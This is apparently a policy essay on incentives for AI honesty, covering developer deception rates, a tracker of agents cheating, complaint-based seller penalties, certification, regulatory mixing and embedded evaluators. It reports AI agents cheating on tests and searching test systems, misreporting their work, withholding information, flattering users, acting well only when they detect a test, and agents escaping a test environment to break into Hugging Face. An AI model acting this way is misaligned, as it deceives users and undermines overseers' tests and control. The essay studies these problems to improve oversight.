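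| Small slant | Someone who compares thousands of answers | Practically nobody | Bias scores, if the lean is large enough |

Omissions and false reports are worse than ordinary blind spots because they can raise the metric that most people watch. A developer that tracks only satisfaction and completed tasks will see them as improvements, and its training will encourage them unless something else discourages them.

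All the claims in the third column are possible, and consumer law does cover misleading omissions. But each claim depends on somebody first noticing the dishonesty, and the second column lists few people who were misled. Researchers and the developer are the most likely to notice. Neither can sue over the harm, and defamation law gives a developer some reason not to look.

### Improvements that nobody forced

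Developers have nevertheless reduced some of these faults without a lawsuit or much of a scandal. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a test in which it had removed the images from questions about charts. The older o3 answered confidently about the missing images 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. In conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, OpenAI found deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of the responses GPT-5 gave after reasoning. A month later, OpenAI and the outside evaluator Apollo Research described training o3 to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information. The rate of these actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%.

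Publicity may have played some part, since Transluce had criticised o3 four months before GPT-5 came out. But few users would have noticed a fall from 4.8% to 2.1%, and no court required one. Research norms and the views of staff are a more likely explanation. Kazeev and Phan point out that developers treat deception by AI as a defect to reduce, although people in sales, politics and public relations expect a good deal of it from each other. They argue that any progress AI has made on honesty has come despite users' immediate preferences. In the multitask model, such a developer has a high γ, the motive to be honest without outside reward.

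AI companies also have a selfish reason to want honest reports, because they use agents for their own research. Owen and Bye write that the misleading write-ups would force a person to check all of an agent's work, which undercuts the value of using AI for research. In this case the developer is the misled customer, and unlike other customers, it can read the logs and retrain the model. This probably helps explain why so much of the visible progress concerns agents rather than, for example, slanted answers about rent control, which don't harm the company's own research.

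Other cases are less clearly voluntary. The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new evaluation modelled on an incident that made front-page news in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI published its estimate of political bias three months after the American executive order on ideology in AI models, so the prospect of government contracts may have contributed. The timing doesn't prove that outside pressure caused the work in either case, but it makes it hard to attribute the work to the company's principles alone.

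This evidence shows that developers do address some faults that outsiders can't see. In each case, though, somebody had already found a way to measure the fault, even if only the company's own researchers used it. The evidence therefore fits quite well with a narrower claim, that developers neglect faults nobody has found a way to measure. There has been much less visible progress on misleading statements about a model's maker, which have also been measured the least.

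Effort that depends on a company's staff can also fade when the staff change or competition gets tougher. One way to make it last is to let outsiders see what the staff see. Anthropic has voluntarily given access to independent evaluators, who can examine much more than a user sees in a conversation. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. One obvious weakness is that the company can withdraw voluntary access.

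### Whether a tracker becomes one more score

Gray Swan's tracker shows outsiders how often AI agents cheat, which they could hardly observe before. According to InternetUA, it is meant to help developers set common safety standards and businesses assess the risks of particular models. The press covered the results within days, including Cawley (2026) in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. A buyer choosing between two agents can now ask why one of them cheats in half its runs.

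It is too early to know whether this will change behaviour. The tracker can't have caused the lowest scores, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, before the tracker launched on 1 December. Those scores suggest that a developer can achieve a low rate before anyone publishes a ranking. Google's results support this too, and they show how much one company's models can differ. Gemini 4 Neon's cheating rate was 8.0%, more than 50 percentage points below Gemini 3.8 Flash's.

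Developers will now have a reason to train for the score. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so a model can't simply memorise them, but it might still learn to recognise what a test generally looks like and behave well only then. Apollo and OpenAI ran into this problem in their experiment. After the training, the models more often remarked in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and this awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

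Cheating can also change form. When Kouremetis told the models not to cheat and threatened them with failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the internet for answers to searching the test's own systems, and the instructions increased cheating in four models. A tracker that tested only for internet searches would have overstated the improvement.

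The score also leaves out disclosure, which is part of honesty. It counts runs in which the agent cheated, whether the agent admitted the shortcut or hid it. An agent that admits a shortcut is much more useful to the person reading its report. If developers focus on the published rate, they could produce agents that rarely cheat but describe mediocre work as a breakthrough, which is closer to what Epoch AI found. Also measuring the share of shortcuts and failures that the agent disclosed would reward agents for admitting them.

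Gray Swan also tests for other faults. It gave Gemini 4 Hydrogen scores of 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users. InternetUA reports that the 17 benchmarks also include one for ideological bias. Testing for several faults makes it harder to improve one score by replacing one fault with another, but unfaithful explanations and quiet omissions are still hard to test for with any fixed set of scenarios.

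Gaming and real improvement would look the same on the tracker. To tell them apart, someone would need to audit a random sample of agents' work for paying customers and compare each report with the log of what the agent did. If a model's cheating score fell from 50% to 5% but its reports to customers became no more accurate, the developer would have improved mainly at passing the test. Developers and their largest customers currently hold most of those logs.

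## Proposals for rewarding honesty directly

A falsehood stops being profitable when people detect it more often, trace it to a company more reliably, or penalize it more heavily. Proposals for rewarding honesty mostly try to change one of these factors. Open rubrics, which state a test's penalty for errors, and judges who are more lenient with lawyers who admit their mistakes both change the size of the reward. Both require someone who can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and many businesses that host other people's AI systems have no such person.

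### A penalty based on complaints

A shopping website with thousands of sellers can't check whether every jacket is waterproof, but it might still be able to make AI sellers honest by using customers' complaints. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested this in simulated markets built from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Language models played 30 competing merchants over several rounds. Each merchant saw some of its product's true features and its rivals' listings, then wrote its own listing. A feature counted as fabricated only if it was missing from the product's full record, so a merchant that correctly guessed a feature it hadn't been shown counted as honest.

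The researchers first tried instructing merchants to be honest, wording the instruction in six ways, including a polite request, an ethical appeal and a checklist. Under pressure to win at all costs, merchants still fabricated 43% to 93% of the features they added, compared with 82% to 99% without the instruction. Only a warning that fabrication would damage their reputation reduced fabrication much, and only with the two commercial models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When AI shoppers compared an honest listing with the same listing plus one invented feature, they chose the one with the invented feature at least 80% of the time.

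The proposed remedy gives each seller a reputation r between 0 and 1, displayed as up to five stars. Sellers with more stars get more customers. Reputation recovers slowly by itself, and after each round it falls by

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

D is the seller's complaint rate, and c sets the overall severity of the penalty. The tolerance τ allows for the mistaken complaints that even honest sellers get. The platform sets τ by estimating the rate of these complaints from the sellers with the fewest complaints, then adding a margin. In the simulation, this background rate was 5% and τ was about 7.5%. The term 1 + λr makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, because customers scrutinise them less and so complain less about the same lie. With λ at about 3.6, each excess complaint adds 4.6 times as much to the penalty for a five-star seller as for a seller with no stars.

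Suppose c is 0.5 and 15% of a five-star seller's customers complain. The penalty is 0.5 × 4.6 × 0.075, or about 0.17, which is nearly one star. The platform can apply it without knowing whether the jacket is waterproof. An honest seller with a 5% complaint rate receives no penalty.

Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty and 96% under three established reputation systems. The rule also gave the best overall result for customers and honest sellers with all four models. But the penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote. They became more honest only when a falling rating triggered a note in their prompt to watch their reputation and sales and reconsider what might have hurt them. The note didn't mention honesty. When merchants also remembered earlier falls, fabrication dropped by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open models,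 and by 17 and 34 points in the two commercial models. A generic note at the same moments had no effect.

The note is part of the seller's own software, so a real platform couldn't rely on it. A seller whose model keeps losing stars would have a reason to install something similar or switch to a better model.

The scheme also depends on misled customers finding out. If fewer than 7.5% of them complain, a seller that invents everything stays within the tolerance and avoids the penalty. Customers can learn whether a jacket is waterproof by wearing it in the rain, although Yang and colleagues describe the features as credence properties, which buyers can't readily verify even after use. The platform also needs honest sellers to be the largest group, or it will set the tolerance too high. And it has to assume a value for λ, since it can't tell from complaints how many misled customers stayed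 silent. When these conditions hold, the rule is hard to game. A seller that lied as much as the tolerance allowed would mislead about 2% of customers, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common.

A similar penalty for chatbots would discourage confident claims that users later find to be false. It would not penalize lucky guesses, omissions or slight bias, and it could make flattery worse. If 4% of users complained about a chatbot that praises every business plan, and 12% complained about one that points out when the money will run out, the rule would lower the candid chatbot's star rating.

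### Certification and who pays for it

Certification aims to improve detection by having experts check what customers can't. Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose that independent certifiers examine AI systems as people use them and award different tiers of certification, as LEED does for green buildings. The lowest tier would rely on evidence that many developers already collect, such as safety tests, monitoring logs and incident records. Higher tiers would require evidence that the system benefits its users. For a system that advises small businesses, that evidence might come from following up with a sample of shops after a year.

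The scheme would be voluntary, so it would work only if buyers cared about the certificate. They may not, since many choose on price, speed or brand. Papakonstantinou and colleagues therefore want certificates to count in purchasing rules and in the decisions of investors and insurers. They point to SOC 2, an audit of how companies protect customers' data, which became almost compulsory because large buyers started demanding it from suppliers. Governments are also showing interest. In June 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a law creating a pilot programme for organisations that verify AI systems.

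The proposal requires certifiers to have no conflict of interest with the AI industry, but does not specify who pays them. A certifier that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

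There is good evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in which a central fund paid the auditors, a lottery assigned them to factories, and a second team re-measured some of the pollution. Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less. AI developers could pay into a similar fund.

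Even an independent certifier can certify only what it can test. To measure flattery, it could submit the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. It could also compare answers with source documents to find omissions, and check agents' reports against their logs. Explanations that don't match the reasoning would be harder to catch, because the certifier would have to plant an influence on the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. It couldn't look for small slants on every subject, since each one takes thousands of answers to detect. A capable model may also detect that it is being tested. Certifying good outcomes wouldn't establish honesty either, because a system could improve outcomes by frightening people away from bad plans.

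### Rules that companies can pass by mixing

Certifiers and regulators have to turn honesty into measurable requirements, and companies can game some of these without improving any model. Suppose a regulator forbids a chatbot from favouring the same side of the rent control debate in more than 60% of its answers. A model that always argues for rent control breaks this rule, and so does one that always argues against it. But a company that sends each question to one of the two at random will favour each side about half the time and pass, even though every user still gets a one-sided answer.

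A limit on false answers doesn't have this weakness. If one model is wrong 10% of the time and another 20%, any mixture of them is wrong between 10% and 20% of the time, so it fails a 5% limit too. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, consider a regulator who sees only a system's output. They prove that the regulator can keep out every company that breaks a rule and admit every company that follows it if and only if all mixtures of failing systems also fail and a technical condition about borderline cases is met. Otherwise the regulator must let some cheats in or keep some compliant companies out.

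In one proposal, a company pays an entry fee and chooses a licence whose value depends on its system's test results. The regulator doesn't ban anyone. Some of these licences work like a series of bets. Suppose the rule requires accuracy above 90%. The licence starts out worth the fee, grows by 5% with each right answer and shrinks by 45% with each wrong one. At exactly 90% accuracy the average change is zero, because 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. A system that is right 95% of the time gains 2.5% per answer on average, and one that is right 80% of the time loses 5%. A company that knows its system is less than 90% accurate therefore has no reason to apply.

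Singh and colleagues warn that checklists are often open to mixing. Suppose a chatbot may be wrong at most 10% of the time and may abstain at most 50% of the time:

| System | Wrong | Abstains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 60% | Fails on abstention |
| B | 14% | 20% | Fails on errors |
| Half A, half B | 9% | 40% | Passes both |

The regulator could replace the two limits with one score that counts each error as three points and each abstention as one. Per 100 questions, A would score 72, B 62 and the mixture 67, so a maximum of 50 would exclude all three. The drawback is that a company could make up for extra errors by abstaining less.

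Mixing models isn't always harmful. Users of the half-and-half chatbot really do face a 9% error rate. If one model puts the supporters' case first in 51% of its answers and another does so in 49%, assigning voters to them at random removes the small slant. Mixing is harmful when each answer misleads its reader and only the average looks fair. A regulator can address this by limiting the share of one-sided answers, because mixing two one-sided models doesn't lower that share.

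The theorem helps regulators write rules for kinds of dishonesty they can already measure, but it doesn't make omissions or unfaithful explanations easier to spot. It also doesn't protect against a system that behaves differently during tests.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can't tell from output alone how a company trains its models or what it already knows about their faults. Anthropic was one of two developers that began letting outsiders see some of this in autumn 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get employee-like access. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.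 Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The most relevant to honesty is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which describes a review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, meaning that a model games its grading. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether models try to subvert their developer's controls. Its publication terms appear in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The arrangements differ a good deal:

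| Evaluator | Access | What the company can keep out of the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of the company's own risk assessors | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a few models, their raw reasoning, and selected tests and transcripts | Non-public information, and all results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
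| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Confidential information, and what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

All three evaluators may explain publicly how these limits affected their conclusions. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot and will give the unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce acknowledges that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

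An example from Anthropic shows what this kind of access can reveal. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may well have been true, but it left out how close the estimate was to a doubling, which outsiders could not have known. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's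 early warning threshold.

The public still can't check much of this. For a related assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a broader right than the one in the table. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers advance faster. Readers could see METR's conclusions but had to trust much of the reasoning, so the evaluation also became something of a credence good.

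That depends heavily on the evaluators' independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies (which METR itself discloses), and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has granted. The last point is the most serious. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and a law could give AI evaluators similar standing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators' work may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

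Evaluators inside a company are well placed to find false reports by agents about their work, explanations that contradict a model's raw reasoning, and false statements about a system's instructions or its maker. With enough conversation logs, they could also measure omissions, flattery and small slants. But the arrangements so far concentrate on models that might escape human control and on how fast AI is speeding up research. None appears to cover everyday omissions, such as a chatbot failing to tell a shop owner about her cash shortfall.

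### Protection for companies that look for errors

If an evaluator records a fault, a plaintiff could demand that record in court, so a developer may be safer not looking for faults. Legal protection for honest searches would remove this incentive.

Other industries already protect people and organisations that report or analyse their own mistakes. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names from the reports. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. American hospitals can analyse medical errors under a law that keeps the analysis out of most lawsuits, though patients can still use their own medical records.

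A similar law for AI might bar plaintiffs from using an audit to prove that the developer knew about an error, as long as the developer reported the error to a regulator and corrected it within 90 days. Victims could still use saved conversations as evidence, as patients can use their medical records. Without that exception, a company could hide damaging facts by putting them in an audit. The deadline might lead a developer to block a person's name if it couldn't correct its model's answers about them in time.

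This protection would cover errors that nobody else was likely to find, unlike the leniency judges show to lawyers who confess after being caught. It could help with any kind of dishonesty that a developer's own researchers can measure, including omissions and false reports of work. But it only removes a reason not to look for dishonesty, so a company that doesn't care about honesty would still have no reason to pay for the search. It would also make almost no difference to small slants, which already carry little legal risk.

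### Bodies that judge truth

Evans and colleagues make the broadest proposal. They want institutions that evaluate whether AI systems meet a standard of truthfulness, some by testing systems before release and others by ruling on disputed statements afterwards. The rulings would mainly improve attribution and make a penalty more likely. The shop owner would have to prove only that the chatbot had made a negligent falsehood (a statement unacceptably likely to be false), not that its bad advice caused her losses.

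Suppose she submits the claim that shops like hers average forty-one repairs a week. The body could ask the model the same question 100 times. If the answers ranged from twenty to sixty, it could conclude that the figure was a guess and rule against the developer, even if forty-one turned out to be right. Such a ruling would penalise unfounded confidence, which courts and customers mostly ignore. The body could also deal with agents' false claims about their own work and false statements about a system or its maker, if it had access to the company's records. It would miss small slants, and it would also miss true but misleading selections of facts, because Evans and colleagues left those out of their standard.

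Developers would have strong reasons to influence such a body. Several competing bodies would make it harder for any company or government to control the verdicts, but developers could then choose the most lenient one. Assigning cases by lottery, as in Gujarat, would prevent that.

The cost would also fall unevenly. If evaluating each new release cost €400,000, a developer with €10 billion in revenue would spend 0.004% of it, while a start-up with €2 million would spend 20%. Fees based on revenue would help small companies. Exempting them would help more, but their chatbots can mislead users just as badly.

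The hardest objection to answer is that officials would control what counts as true, because a body that judges truth can be wrong without being corrupt. In March 2020 the World Health Organization stated as fact that Covid-19 was not airborne, and it later accepted that it was. A body that followed official advice that month might have penalised a chatbot for correctly saying that the virus spread through the air. Evans and colleagues would penalise only plain falsehoods, but many officials thought the claim of airborne spread was a plain falsehood.

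The repeated question about bicycle repairs avoids much of this danger, because the body doesn't need to know how many repairs a shop really gets. It only has to see that the model gives a different figure each time without expressing uncertainty. However, a model that gave the same false figure every time would pass, so catching consistent falsehoods would still require the body to decide what is true.
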